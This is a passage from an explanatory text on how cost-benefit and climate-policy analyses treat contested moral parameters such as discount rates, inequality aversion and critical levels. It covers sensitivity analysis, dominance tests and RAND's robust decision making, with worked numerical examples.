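η ranked first for the total welfare of all generations, which Anderson and colleagues take as support for the view that the discounting parameters are of primary importance. But η also sets the scale on which the model measures welfare. In the standard formula, c^(1−η)/(1−η), a person who consumes 10 units has a welfare of −0.63 if η is 1.5 and −0.10 if η is 2, although their consumption is the same. Part of the variance thus comes from a change of units. It is safer to measure the effect of η on something with a fixed unit, such as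 the carbon price, or on which option wins.

### What a probability distribution means for a value judgement

To calculate a Sobol index, an analyst must give every input a probability distribution, and the choice of distribution can decide which input looks most important. Suppose growth is 2%, so that the discount rate is ρ + 2η in percentage points, and η is equally likely to take any value from 1 to 2. If ρ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 3%, it accounts for 69% of the variance in the discount rate. If the range for ρ is only 0 to 1%, its share falls to 20% and η accounts for most of the variance. The shape of the distribution also matters. If ρ is equally likely to be 0 or 3%, with nothing in between, it accounts for 87%.

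For an empirical input such as the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, a distribution can summarise the evidence, and new evidence can correct it. The meaning of a 30% probability that ρ is zero is less clear. It might be one person's degree of belief, in which case the index reflects that person's moral uncertainty and someone else's index may differ. It might instead be the share of experts who hold the view. Zero was far more popular among the surveyed philosophers than among the economists, so the index would then depend on which profession the analyst asked.

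An analyst may also spread the probability evenly just to explore the model, as Anderson and colleagues did. They justified this by saying they lacked prior information about the inputs, and they called the width of the intervals "admittedly arbitrary". This is a reasonable way to learn how a model behaves, but the resulting percentages don't measure how likely any moral view is to be right.

Researchers often use global sensitivity analysis to decide what to study, since studying the most influential input should reduce the uncertainty most. More data can narrow the uncertainty about the cost of clean energy, but it can't settle the value of ρ. A high sensitivity index for a moral parameter at best suggests that the parameter is worth discussing.

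A parameter can also account for a large share of the variance without ever flipping the verdict. If only the discount rate varies, it accounts for all the variance in a flood barrier's value, even if the barrier is worth building at every rate in the range.

Analysts should usually keep moral parameters out of the probability distribution. They can instead take each pair of ρ and η that someone defends, sample the empirical inputs, and record how often each option wins. Suppose a project wins in 90% of runs with one party's values and 20% with another's. Weighting the two parties equally in a single distribution would give 55%, which matches neither party's view and hides the disagreement.

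### The dispute over the Stern Review's sensitivity analysis

The Stern Review is the best-known case in which critics attacked the sensitivity analysis itself. Its main estimates used a single pair of moral parameters, and Stern's team produced a sensitivity analysis after critics contested those estimates. In 2010, Saltelli and d'Hombres's *Sensitivity analysis didn't help* criticized how both Stern and his opponents had tested their results. Anderson and colleagues classify both sides' methods as one-at-a-time.

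The 2010 critique called for varying the uncertain inputs together, according to a statistical design. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) summarise its findings in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*. Neither side had carried out such an analysis, and both had taken highly uncertain numbers, including discount rates, at face value in calculations extending two centuries ahead. Both had also understated the uncertainty in their inputs, because a fuller account would have left the results indeterminate. The critique concluded that each side appeared to be using its model to support a moral position it already held.

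The objection to the method is sound. Nordhaus did slightly more than it implies, since his third DICE run changed ρ and η together, but three runs cover very few of the possible combinations of values.

The complaint about taking discount rates at face value is weaker for ρ. Stern defended his value on ethical grounds, and someone who accepts those grounds has no reason to mix in values of ρ they consider unjust. Any cost-benefit analysis must start from some moral position, but readers can fairly demand to see which conclusions depend on it, and a single pair of parameter values cannot show that.

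*Response to ‘The Stern Review: A Dual Critique’*, an article in *World Economics*, defended the Review against earlier critics of its assessment of climate impacts. It argued that the Review represented different social and economic futures, explained the main sources of doubt, and did not understate the uncertainty. This defence concerns physical impacts such as coastal flooding and food shortages. Even if it succeeds, it does not show what would have happened had the Review varied its moral and empirical inputs together.

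### Sensitivity auditing

Saltelli and several colleagues developed a broader procedure called *sensitivity auditing*, which examines how people built and used a model as well as how its results respond to its inputs. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, set out a checklist of seven rules, which in paraphrase are:

1. Check whether the mathematics is there to impress. Large models carry authority and discourage criticism, so a model's size should suit its purpose and the evidence behind it.
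2. Look for hidden assumptions, including any that the modellers themselves have forgotten.
3. Check whether anyone has understated or exaggerated the uncertainty in the inputs.
4. Find the assumptions that drive the result before a critic does.
5. Publish the model and explain it well enough for outsiders to examine it.
6. Ask whether the calculation addresses the right problem, who stands to lose, and whether it leaves out their concerns.
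7. Carry out a thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analysis.

A Dutch study of power lines illustrates the search for hidden assumptions. The government asked its public health institute how many cases of childhood leukaemia overhead lines would cause if the statistical association were causal. The institute estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, on top of roughly 110 nationwide. Researchers later listed 35 assumptions behind that figure and held a workshop, with some of the institute's experts, to rank them by influence and judge how well supported each was. The most influential assumptions had the weakest support, and many involved value judgements. The most troublesome were in numbers the institute had taken from other disciplines rather than in its own calculations.

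Moral parameters can enter an evaluation in the same way. An analyst who takes a social cost of carbon from a government table also adopts the discount rate used to calculate it. Varying the discount rate elsewhere in the evaluation will then leave the largest climate benefit unchanged, and the verdict may look robust only because the analyst did not vary the rate used in the carbon figure.

The rule about choosing the right calculation reaches value judgements that no parameter represents. Lo Piano and her or his co-authors

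 apply it to PISA, the international test that the OECD gives to 15-year-olds. They argue that the test treats education only as a means to economic growth and leaves out aims such as personal development. Recalculating the scores with different inputs would not reveal that choice. In the same way, varying ρ and η will never show that a discounting model treats everyone alive at a given time as equally rich.

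The checklist also guards against exaggerated uncertainty. Saltelli and colleagues give the example of manufacturers who stressed scientific doubt to delay stricter limits on beryllium, a toxic metal. An opponent of a policy could do the same with a moral parameter by widening its range until some values reverse the verdict. Stating a reason for each bound makes this harder.

The rules guide an auditor's judgement but do not produce a score, so two auditors may disagree about whether a model addresses the right question. An auditor who dislikes a conclusion can also always find another assumption to contest. The checklist's record on the Stern Review is less independent than it looks. Lo Piano and colleagues report that Stern's sensitivity analysis appeared weak under sensitivity auditing, but they rely on the 2010 critique, and Saltelli co-wrote both works.

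### A robust emissions path at two discount rates

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, a climate study from July 2026, shows how far a sensitivity test of the discount rate can support a claim of robustness. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues built 100 versions of an integrated assessment model by combining five scenarios for population and economic growth, two climate models, two accounts of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of climate damage. They calculated the best emissions path for each version, then tested every path in all 100 versions, which gave 10,000 results.

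For each result, they measured *regret*, which is how much worse a path did than the best path for that version. They called the path with the smallest worst-case regret the most robust. "Robust" here means something different than it does in "robust verdict", because the chosen path need not be the best in every version, or even in most.

The chosen path cut net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050, earlier than about 80% of the candidate paths. Across the 100 versions, warming under this path peaked at 2.2°C on average and 2.6°C at worst, whereas some other paths reached 5°C in some versions. Giving every version equal probability and maximising expected welfare produced a path that reached zero almost 30 years later.

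The difference arises because cutting emissions too little can be a far worse mistake than cutting them too much. When a path exceeded the ideal cumulative emissions by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon, the average regret was about four times as high as when it fell short by the same amount, and the maximum regret was about fifteen times as high. The largest regrets came from versions in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

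All of these results used ρ = 0.5% and η = 1, the median for each parameter in the survey of economists by Drupp and his co-authors. The team then repeated the analysis with ρ = 1% and η = 1.5, from a recent version of DICE. With growth at 2%, the two pairs give discount rates of 2.5% and 4%.

The higher rate generally led to slower cuts, but it had little effect on some of the fastest paths, because they were already at the model's cap on how quickly emissions can fall. It made more difference where damages were moderate. Two main findings held: the most robust path involved rapid cuts, and cutting too little caused much more regret than cutting too much.

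Rennels and colleagues describe these findings as robust to the choice of discount rate, but they tested only two settings, which is thin support. They raised ρ and η together, so the test cannot separate the two effects. They mention Stern's values as a possible third setting but did not run them. This probably matters less, since a lower rate would normally favour faster cuts. The more important omission is at the upper end, where they tested nothing close to the 7% that the White House office uses.

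The team hypothesises that the findings would weaken at a high enough discount rate, because the worst future damages would shrink until cutting too little was no longer so much worse than cutting too much. Even the paths designed for the most pessimistic versions would then involve much slower cuts. The team does not estimate the rate at which this would happen, so the switching value remains unknown. Finding it would mean raising ρ and η separately, in small steps, until a slower path had the smallest worst-case regret. Each step would require recalculating all 100 paths and all 10,000 results, because the discount rate affects both the paths the model produces and their scores.

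## Finding verdicts that hold for every value in the range

If no switching value lies inside the range, the verdict is robust. Economists usually study such verdicts through a slightly broader idea, *dominance*. V(a, θ) is the value of option a when the moral parameters equal θ. Option a dominates option b if V(a, θ) is at least as high as V(b, θ) for every θ in the range, and higher for some.

Suppose a council is comparing four flood schemes, and the parties defend discount rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. The table shows the net value of each scheme.

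| Scheme | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea wall | 90 | 40 | 15 |
| Raised houses | 80 | 39 | 25 |
| Pumps | 50 | 38 | 30 |
| Embankment | 80 | 35 | 10 |

The sea wall and the raised houses both dominate the embankment. The raised houses tie with the embankment at 1% and beat it at the other two rates. The council can therefore drop the embankment, but it cannot rank the other three schemes this way, because each beats each of the others at one or more rates. Dominance gives an *incomplete ranking*, which orders some pairs of options but not others.

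Two unranked options are not equally good. If the wall and the pumps were equally good, adding one unit to the pumps' value at every rate would make the pumps better. But the wall would still be better at 1% and the pumps at 5%, so the two would remain unranked.

To check whether one option dominates another, the analyst has to compare them at each parameter value. Comparing only their lowest and highest values can miss dominance. The wall is worth between 15 and 90 and the embankment between 10 and 80, so the intervals overlap almost completely, yet the wall is worth more at every rate.

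An option can also be worth keeping even if it is never the best. The raised houses are not the best scheme at any of the three rates, but no other scheme dominates them, and they are never more than 10 units behind the best.

### Checking only the corners

A range usually contains infinitely many values, so the analyst can't test them all. For weights, a simple method makes this unnecessary. It requires each option's value to be linear in the weights, meaning that the value is the sum of the option's effects, each multiplied by its weight. The range must also be a *polytope*, a region with flat sides and corners, such as a triangle or a box.

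Under those conditions, the difference in value between two options is also linear in the weights. Every point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so the difference at any point is the same weighted average of the differences at the corners. So if one option is at least as good as the other at every corner, it is at least as good throughout the polytope.

For example, a bus subsidy might give poor households £30 million a year and cost middle-income households £20 million and rich households £5 million. An extra pound to a rich household has a weight of 1. The parties defend weights from 1 to 5 for poor households (p) and from 1 to 4 for middle-income households (m), but all agree that p is at least as high as m. The subsidy's net value, in millions, is 30p − 20m − 5. The region of permitted weights has four corners.

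| p | m | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +5 |
| 4 | 4 | +35 |
| 5 | 4 | +65 |
| 5 | 1 | +125 |

The subsidy wins at all four corners, so it wins for every pair of weights the parties allow. The parties all agree that a pound matters at least as much to a poor household as to a middle-income one. An analyst who forgot this would also test p = 1 with m = 4, get −55, and wrongly report that the verdict depends on the weights.

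The number of corners doubles with each weight that varies independently between two limits, so ten weights have 1,024. But the analyst needs to check only the corner that is worst for the option being tested. At that corner, each weight is at its lowest where the option does better than its rival and at its highest where the option does worse. When the parties also agree on an order among the weights, standard linear programming software can find the worst corner.

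### Why the corner check fails for discount rates

Suppose a project costs 100 now, earns 230 after one year and costs 132 to close down after two. Its net value at a discount rate of r is

−100 + 230/(1 + r) − 132/(1 + r)²

| Discount rate | Net value |
|---|---|
| 5% | −0.68 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 15% | +0.19 |
| 20% | 0 |
| 25% | −0.48 |

The project loses at both ends of a range from 5% to 25% but gains in the middle. Testing only the ends would miss this, as with the mine in the previous section. The corner check fails because the project's value is not linear in r.

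Checking the two ends is still enough when the yearly flows change sign only once, as in an ordinary investment, where the costs come before the benefits. Such a project has at most one switching rate, so if it is worth doing at both ends of the range, it is worth doing at every rate in between. To compare two projects, the analyst subtracts one set of flows from the other and counts the sign changes in the difference.

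The corner check also works again if the analyst varies discount factors instead of the discount rate. A discount factor is the weight on a particular year. With weights of 1, v₁ and v₂, the project is worth −100 + 230v₁ − 132v₂, which is linear. Suppose the parties agree only that no year counts for more than an earlier one and that no weight is negative. The permitted pairs of v₁ and v₂ form a triangle, with these corners:

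- v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 0, where the project is worth −100
- v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0, where it is worth +130
- v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 1, where it is worth −2

A project's running total in any year is the sum of its flows up to that year. If the running total never falls below zero, the project is at least as good as doing nothing for everyone who never gives a later year more weight than an earlier one. Economists call this kind of test *time dominance*, and Dietz and Matei (2016), in *Spaces for Agreement*, trace it to work from the early 1980s. Its main weakness, they point out, is that an option with a higher initial cost can never dominate, however large its later benefits. This is because the permitted weights include those of a person who cares about nothing after today, and that person rejects every investment.

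### Comparing people's welfare only roughly

The economist Amartya Sen applied the same reasoning to the weights that an evaluation puts on different people's welfare. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970), he observed that economists had assumed either that different people's welfare was fully comparable, as Alfred Marshall did, or that it was not comparable at all, as Lionel Robbins did. Sen noted that people's judgements often fit neither extreme, and he developed a continuum of positions in between.

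The usual illustration is the emperor Nero burning Rome. Suppose the fire gives Nero 50 units of welfare and takes 10 units from each of 1,000 other Romans. Someone who thinks different people's welfare scales cannot be compared must allow any positive weights, including one that makes a unit of Nero's welfare count 300 times as much as anyone else's. With that weight, his gain counts as 15,000, more than the total loss of 10,000, so they cannot conclude that the fire made things worse overall. But if a unit of Nero's welfare can count for at most 100 times as much as anyone else's, his gain counts as at most 5,000, and the fire made things worse overall under every permitted weight.

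When only one set of weights is permitted, every pair of options can be ranked. Permitting more sets leaves fewer pairs ranked, until, with all positive weights permitted, one option beats another only if somebody gains and nobody loses. A verdict may not need precise weights. In Nero's case, the parties could disagree a hundredfold about how much weight he should get and still condemn the fire.

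### Agreement among everyone who is averse to inequality

In the same year, the economist Anthony Atkinson published a result about inequality that covers a much larger set of views than any range for η. He considered ways of dividing a fixed total income. People who hold these views apply the same function to each person's income and add up the resulting values. The function can have any shape, as long as more income is always better and each extra pound is worth less to a richer person.

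Atkinson asked when all these evaluators would agree. The answer depends on the *Lorenz curve*, which shows what share of total income goes to the poorest tenth of people, the poorest fifth and so on. All the evaluators prefer one distribution to another exactly when its Lorenz curve is never lower than the other's and is higher somewhere. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and welfare in market economies*, call this result surprising. A tribute to Atkinson, Aaberge et al. (2017), credits his paper with radically changing how economists think about measuring inequality, and notes that Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas in 1969.

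Here are three ways to divide 100 units among four people.

| Plan | Incomes | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 30, 60, 100 |
| Y | 5, 25, 25, 45 | 5, 30, 55, 100 |
| Z | 12, 13, 35, 40 | 12, 25, 60, 100 |

Plan X's running totals are never lower than Y's, so every evaluator prefers X. A government could turn Y into X by moving 5 units from the second-poorest person to the poorest, and another 5 from the richest to the second-richest. Both transfers go from a richer person to a poorer one without changing their order, so anyone who values a unit more when a poorer person has it must approve of them.

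The Lorenz curves of X and Z cross, because the poorest person has more under Z but the two poorest people together have more under X. With the standard formula for η, X ranks higher for every value above zero up to about 3.1, and Z ranks higher beyond that. The ranking therefore changes within the full range of answers in the economists' survey, 0 to 5, but holds throughout a range of 1 to 3. Crossing curves show only that some inequality-averse evaluator would disagree with the ranking, and that evaluator may hold a view that no party to the decision shares.

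Atkinson (2008), in *More on the measurement of inequality*, written in 1973, examined which comparisons remain possible when the curves cross. He used third-order stochastic dominance, which adds the assumption that a transfer from richer to poorer matters more when both people have lower incomes. This assumption settles some of these comparisons but not the one between X and Z, because evaluators with η = 2 and η = 4 both accept it and still disagree.

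### Time-stochastic dominance

People disagree about how climate policy should weigh both time and risk. Dietz and Matei combined time dominance with *stochastic dominance*, a similar test for risky options, to look for emissions targets that people could support whatever their exact views on either. They assumed that this disagreement was legitimate and would last.

Their evaluators rank policies by expected discounted utility,

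∫ v(t) · E[u(c(t))] dt

where u and c(t) are utility and consumption per person as before, E averages over the possible outcomes and v(t) is the weight on time t. Instead of choosing formulas for v and u, Dietz and Matei define classes of them:

- V₁ contains every v that falls over time.
- V₂ contains those in V₁ that fall more and more slowly.
- U₁ contains every u for which more consumption is never worse.
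- U₂ contains those in U₁ that never favour taking risks for their own sake.

Combining V₁ with U₁ covers anyone who discounts later welfare at all, whatever their attitude to risk. V₁ excludes ρ = 0 but includes rates arbitrarily close to zero, so agreement across the whole class extends to zero.

To compare a climate policy with doing nothing, let F(z, w) be the probability that consumption at time w is z or less under the policy, and G(z, w) the same probability without it. Everyone in V₁ and U₁ at least weakly prefers the policy if

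D(z, t) = ∫₀ᵗ [G(z, w) − F(z, w)] dw ≥ 0

for every consumption level z and every time t. In other words, the policy must never leave a greater accumulated probability of low consumption, wherever one draws the line for "low" and whenever one stops counting. If the evaluators also reject risk-seeking, a weaker condition is enough. The analyst adds up D from the lowest consumption level upwards and checks that this total is never negative, which allows gains at low levels of consumption to make up for losses at higher ones.

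Dietz and Matei applied both tests to a version of DICE with eight random inputs, including productivity growth, the cost of clean energy, the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide and the damage from severe warming. They ran the model 1,000 times for each of six policies. One was business as usual, and the other five capped the average atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide at levels from 650 parts per million down to 450.

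None of the caps, even the loosest, passed either test. One reason is that emissions cuts cost money decades before they prevent much damage. Another is that in some runs productivity grows very slowly, so people are poor, emissions stay low, and even mild cuts cost more than they save.

### "Almost" dominance

Strict dominance can fail because of evaluators whom hardly anyone would take seriously. In an example Dietz and Matei borrow from the economist Haim Levy, a gamble pays $1 million with 99% probability and 50 cents otherwise, and the alternative is $1 for certain. Stochastic dominance doesn't rank the gamble higher, because U₁ includes a person who values money up to $1 but no further. For that person the gamble is worth 0.995 (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5), slightly less than the certain dollar.

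*Almost* dominance leaves such people out. The analyst adds up D wherever it is negative, ignoring the sign, and divides by the total size of D across all times and consumption levels. Dietz and Matei call this share γ. They prove that the policy is at least as good for everyone in V₁ and U₁ who meets a limit on how unevenly they value consumption. The limit applies to the product of how fast v is falling at a given time and the value of a little extra consumption at a given level. The highest such product must be no more than 1/γ − 1 times the lowest. A separate, much looser limit applies to the final period.

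| Cap (parts per million) | γ, compared with business as usual | Highest permitted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 650 | 0.009% | about 11,000 |
| 600 | 0.045% | about 2,200 |
| 550 | 0.092% | about 1,100 |
| 500 | 0.188% | about 530 |
| 450 | 0.388% | about 257 |

When Dietz and Matei compared the caps in pairs, the stricter cap in each pair almost dominated the looser one, with γ between 0.3% and 3.7%. They concluded that almost everyone would choose even tough emissions targets, except people with arguably "extreme" preferences.

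These small shares depend partly on rare outcomes. In a few runs, a highly sensitive climate combines with steep damages, and emissions cuts then make people in later centuries far richer than they would otherwise be. These runs greatly increase the total D, so the early losses are a smaller share of it. Dietz and Matei acknowledge that their results depend heavily on these inputs, and that there is essentially no evidence on damages at high temperatures. An economist who thought catastrophic damage less likely could get a larger γ, and so a narrower agreement, without changing any moral parameter.

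### Who decides what is extreme

In *Is there space for agreement on climate change?*, a working paper on the same analysis, Dietz and Matei (2013) call the definition of an extreme preference "clearly subjective". They suggest one way to set the limits, which other researchers had tried in a laboratory. The experimenters offer people a series of gambles, assume that no participant is extreme, and set the limits by the choices of the most cautious and most daring. This gives the limits some basis in behaviour, but people's choices about their own small gambles are weak evidence of what a government owes to people in 2200.

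Dietz and Matei argue that their violations are mostly so small that this problem hardly affects them. Whether they are right depends on which ordinary views fall inside the limits. *Time-Stochastic Dominance and iso-elastic discounted utility functions* (Pottier 2015) examines this by translating Dietz and Matei's classes into pairs of ρ and η.

The translation is easy to approximate by hand. With constant ρ and η, the ratio is e^(ρT) × k^η, where T is the number of years in the comparison and k is the highest consumption divided by the lowest. The table below uses 200 years and a tenfold spread in consumption. Both figures are probably too low for this model, and higher figures would put more views outside the limits.

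| Values | Ratio | 450 over business as usual (limit 257) | 450 over 500 (limit 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.1%, η = 1 (Stern) | 12 | Inside | Inside |
| ρ = 0.5%, η = 1 (economists' medians) | 27 | Inside | Just outside |
| ρ = 0, η = 2 (three of the philosophers) | 100 | Inside | Outside |
| ρ = 1.5%, η = 2 | 2,000 | Outside | Outside |
| ρ = 3%, η = 1 (Nordhaus's starting values) | 4,000 | Outside | Outside |

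On these figures, the guarantee covers Stern but not Nordhaus. It also leaves out ρ = 1.5% with η = 2, the values that Dietz and Matei used as "representative" when they designed the five caps. So a γ well below 1% can still leave out views that economists commonly hold, and it is misleading to call everyone outside the limits "extreme".

Someone whose ρ and η fall outside the limits may still prefer the cap, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The analyst can check by calculating expected discounted utility with that person's ρ and η. A sensible procedure is to use almost dominance to find the views that certainly agree, then test the remaining views that people actually hold one at a time.

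### Critical-range utilitarianism and greedy neutrality

Requiring agreement across a whole range has another drawback, which philosophers have studied most closely in population ethics. Many people feel that adding a person with a moderately good life makes the world neither better nor worse. A single critical level fits this feeling badly, because adding a life is then neutral only if its welfare is exactly at that level. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson instead proposed *critical-range utilitarianism*, which uses a range of critical levels and counts one outcome as better than another only if it is better for every level in the range.

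For a critical level c, the value of a population is its total welfare minus c for each person. This value is linear in c, so a verdict that holds at both ends of the range also holds for every value in between. If the range runs from 0 to 10, it is enough to check 0 and 10.

| Outcome | Value at c = 0 | Value at c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A: three people at 20 | 60 | 30 |
| B: three at 20, one more at 5 | 65 | 25 |
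| C: three at 19, one more at 5 | 62 | 22 |
| D: three at 21, one more at 5 | 68 | 28 |

B is better than A at one end of the range and worse at the other, so adding the fourth person is neither an improvement nor a loss, which is the result the theory is designed to give.

Using a range also avoids some unwelcome conclusions. With a critical level of 0, a thousand people at level 1 (a total of 1,000) are better than ten people at level 50 (a total of 500). The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name Repugnant Conclusion to the general claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than any smaller, happier one. With a critical level of 10, adding one person at −1, whose life is worse than nothing, is better than adding three people at 5, because adding the one person subtracts 11 from the total and adding the three subtracts 15. Neither claim follows from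 critical-range utilitarianism, because each holds at only one end of the range.

John Broome objected in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that this kind of neutrality is "greedy". In outcome C, the three existing people each lose a unit of welfare and the fourth person is born at level 5. The loss is bad and the birth is supposed to be neutral, so C should be worse than A. But C is better than A at c = 0, so C does not count as worse under the theory. The same problem arises with benefits, because D does not count as better than A even though all three existing people gain and a fourth is born.

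The effect grows with the number of births. If a policy adds a million people at level 5, the theory cannot rank it against the status quo unless existing people gain or lose at least 5 million units in total. A disaster that hurts many people might then not count as making the world worse if it also changes how many people are born.

Defenders of the range can reply that adding a life can matter a great deal even when it is "neither better nor worse", because it is much better at one end of the range and much worse at the other. A small loss to other people therefore need not settle the comparison, just as a small pay rise need not settle a choice between two very different careers. This reply explains why C and A are unranked, but its defenders must give up the simple idea that creating a moderately happy person leaves everything else as it was.

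Broome preferred to say that there is one critical level with a vague value. On that view, it is indeterminate whether C is worse than A, whereas critical-range utilitarianism holds that C is definitely not worse. The calculations are the same, so a government would still have no clear ranking to act on.

The objection has less force when the range represents disagreement between people. The loss to the three existing people lowers C's value by 3 for every party, so B is better than C throughout the range and nobody has a reason to choose C if B is available. An analyst who reports a split verdict on C and A is therefore not claiming that the loss has stopped mattering.

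A narrower range also makes neutrality less greedy. If c runs only from 4 to 6, adding a person at level 5 is still neutral, but C becomes worse than A and D becomes better than A. This restores both verdicts, but it excludes everyone who sets the critical level at zero, as total utilitarians do.

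## Applying RAND's robust decision making to disagreement about values

Dominance tests can only compare existing options. When no existing option is best at every value in the range, the parties can look for a new one that more of them would accept. They can do this with *robust decision making* (RDM), a method from the American policy research institute RAND. RDM users test a strategy over many possible futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and change it so that it fails less often.

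RDM's developers were mainly concerned with unreliable forecasts. In *Embedding (some) benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, one of them, Lempert (2014), defined deep uncertainty only in terms of models and probabilities, not values. Applying RDM to moral disagreement therefore takes some adaptation.

### How an RDM analysis works

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes RDM through the case of a water agency in Southern California. In 2005 the agency wrote a long-range plan that relied on more groundwater and recycled water but ignored climate change. Two years later, RAND helped it re-examine the plan.

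An RDM analysis begins by framing the decision. The parties list the uncertainties they cannot control, the levers they can use, the relationships that connect actions to results, and the measures they will use to judge those results. For the water agency, the uncertainties included the future climate and the price of imported water, and the levers included recycling and storing water in wet years. A computer model supplied the relationships. The measure was the combined cost of the plan and any shortages up to 2030.

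The analysts then ran the plan through 200 futures, each with its own assumptions. The agency counted the plan as a failure if it cost at least 20% more than planners had estimated. By that standard, it failed in about 120 of them.

*Scenario discovery* is the search for what the failures have in common. Three of the six uncertain factors explained the high costs, which arose when precipitation declined by at least 10%, the share of it that reached the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imports more than expected. If any of these three conditions was absent, the plan did reasonably well.

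The agency could now revise the plan to address that combination. One version kept the early investments but added a check every five years, with further action if the gap between supply and demand grew too large. This alone cut failures to about 30. Adopting every improvement at once would have prevented almost all failures but was the hardest version to carry out. After comparing the trade-offs, the agency chose the checks every five years with some extra recycling and storage, which left 25 failures.

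RAND reports that the process built support for the plan even among ratepayers who doubted climate change. This is RAND's account of its own work, but the result has a plausible explanation. Some of the extra spending would happen only if a shortfall appeared, so doubters would not have to pay for it if they turned out to be right.

### Agreeing on the decision first

Most policy analysis starts by getting everyone to agree on the assumptions, then ranks the options. Lempert calls this "agree-on-assumptions" and contrasts it with "agree-on-decisions" methods such as RDM, which start with a proposed strategy and leave the assumptions open until the parties have seen how much the decision depends on them. His argument for the change is partly political, since opponents of a recommendation based on a forecast can attack the forecast, which may be harder to defend than the recommendation.

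In a dispute over terrorism insurance, analysts fixed an assumption too early. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government began guaranteeing insurers against very large losses from terrorism. When Congress debated renewing the guarantee in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that, after a large attack, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners.

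RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs, and two of them largely determined whether the guarantee saved money. They were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. According to Lempert and colleagues, almost any share above zero would have reversed the two agencies' conclusion. The parties could see how extreme an assumption the case against renewal required, so they didn't have to predict what Congress would do.

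### Scenario discovery and the PRIM algorithm

Scenario discovery amounts to finding a switching value when only one factor is uncertain, but analysts need an algorithm when many are. A common choice is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

Each future is a point in a box that has one dimension for each uncertain factor. PRIM starts with the whole box and tries cutting a thin slice, often containing about 5% of the points, from each side. It makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining points, then repeats this on the smaller box. This produces a series of shrinking boxes, and the analyst chooses one to describe where the strategy fails.

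Two measures guide that choice. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that lie inside the box. *Density* is the share of points inside the box that are failures. Suppose a strategy fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and a box contains 240 futures, including 180 of the failures. The box's coverage is 90% (180/200) and its density is 75% (180/240). Shrinking the box usually raises density but lowers coverage. Analysts also prefer a box with few conditions because it is easier to understand. A box with two conditions may be more useful in a meeting than a slightly more accurate one with six.

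### Benefit-cost analysis over many ethical views

Lempert argues that benefit-cost analysis and RDM can work together. In benefit-cost analysis, analysts usually value consequences in money and favour options whose benefits exceed their costs. They also assume that they know the probabilities, and they give officials a finished ranking. Lempert would keep the money values and the comparison of benefits with costs, but would replace the assumed probabilities and the finished ranking when uncertainty is deep.

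In his version, each run calculates the costs and benefits of one policy under one set of assumptions. The assumptions can include forecasts and contested values, such as the value of a life. A run counts as a success if benefits exceed costs. After thousands of runs, the analyst can see which policies succeed across a wide range of views and which combinations of beliefs and values make a policy fail.

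For example, a safety rule might cost £60 million and save between 5 and 20 lives. If a life is worth £10 million, the rule succeeds if it saves more than six lives. At £4 million it has to save more than 15, and at £2 million it can't succeed, because it would have to save more than 30. Better evidence about the number of lives saved could settle whether the rule succeeds for someone who values a life at £4 million or £10 million, but would make no difference to someone who uses £2 million.

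Lempert's main worked example is the Port of Los Angeles's decision whether to protect a container terminal against extreme sea level rise. Protection would be cheap during the terminal's next major upgrade and expensive at any other time. He and two colleagues tested protection under 500 combinations of five deeply uncertain quantities. It failed the benefit-cost test in about two thirds of them, but in a few it saved up to 20 times its cost.

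Scenario discovery showed that protection was worth paying for if the sea rose fast and soon, storms became markedly worse, and the terminal lasted at least 50 years. The team calculated that a risk-neutral decision maker should consider protection if this scenario's probability was above 7%. They assessed the evidence only after calculating this threshold. They put the probability of the required sea level rise at 14% to 16%, but found little support for the required increase in storms, and the port had never kept a terminal for that long. They concluded that the port could reasonably leave this terminal unprotected.

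The port example does not test disagreement about values. It used a single discount rate, which Lempert considered uncontroversial because one organisation was comparing its own present and future spending. It also counted only the port's finances, leaving out wider effects on society. The example shows that benefit-cost analysis can be used within RDM, but the claim that the combination can handle many ethical views needs other support.

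An RDM study can include moral disagreement by varying a moral parameter alongside the forecasts, by keeping several objectives separate and unweighted, or by analysing each party's worldview in turn.

### Values as one more uncertain input

Robust decision making (RDM) needs the fewest changes if analysts vary a moral parameter alongside the forecasts. DeCanio and colleagues do this outside RDM, using the same mathematics for disagreement over the discount rate as for uncertainty about economic growth.

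Scenario discovery can then describe the moral views under which a strategy fails, but PRIM's boxes may describe them badly. The earlier project, which costs 100 now and returns 500 in 40 years, fails when ρ + ηg is above 4.1%. If growth is 2% and the analyst samples ρ evenly from 0 to 3% and η evenly from 1 to 2, the project fails in about 63% of the runs.

| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
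| ρ above 2.1% | 47% | 100% |
| ρ above 1% | 89% | 85% |

The narrower box misses more than half of the failures. The wider one includes people whose values support the project, such as someone with ρ = 1.5% and η = 1, who would discount at 3.5%. Neither box fits well because the line between success and failure slopes across both parameters, while the sides of a box run parallel to the axes. The analyst can avoid this problem by using the combined rate, ρ + ηg, as a single factor. The port study similarly combined the speed and starting date of rapid sea level rise into one condition.

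A more serious difficulty arises after scenario discovery. The port's analysts could use evidence to judge how likely their scenario was, but analysts can't do this for a region of moral views. They can instead report which parties hold values inside the failure region, and then ask whether changing the project would keep it from failing by those parties' values.

### Values as separate objectives

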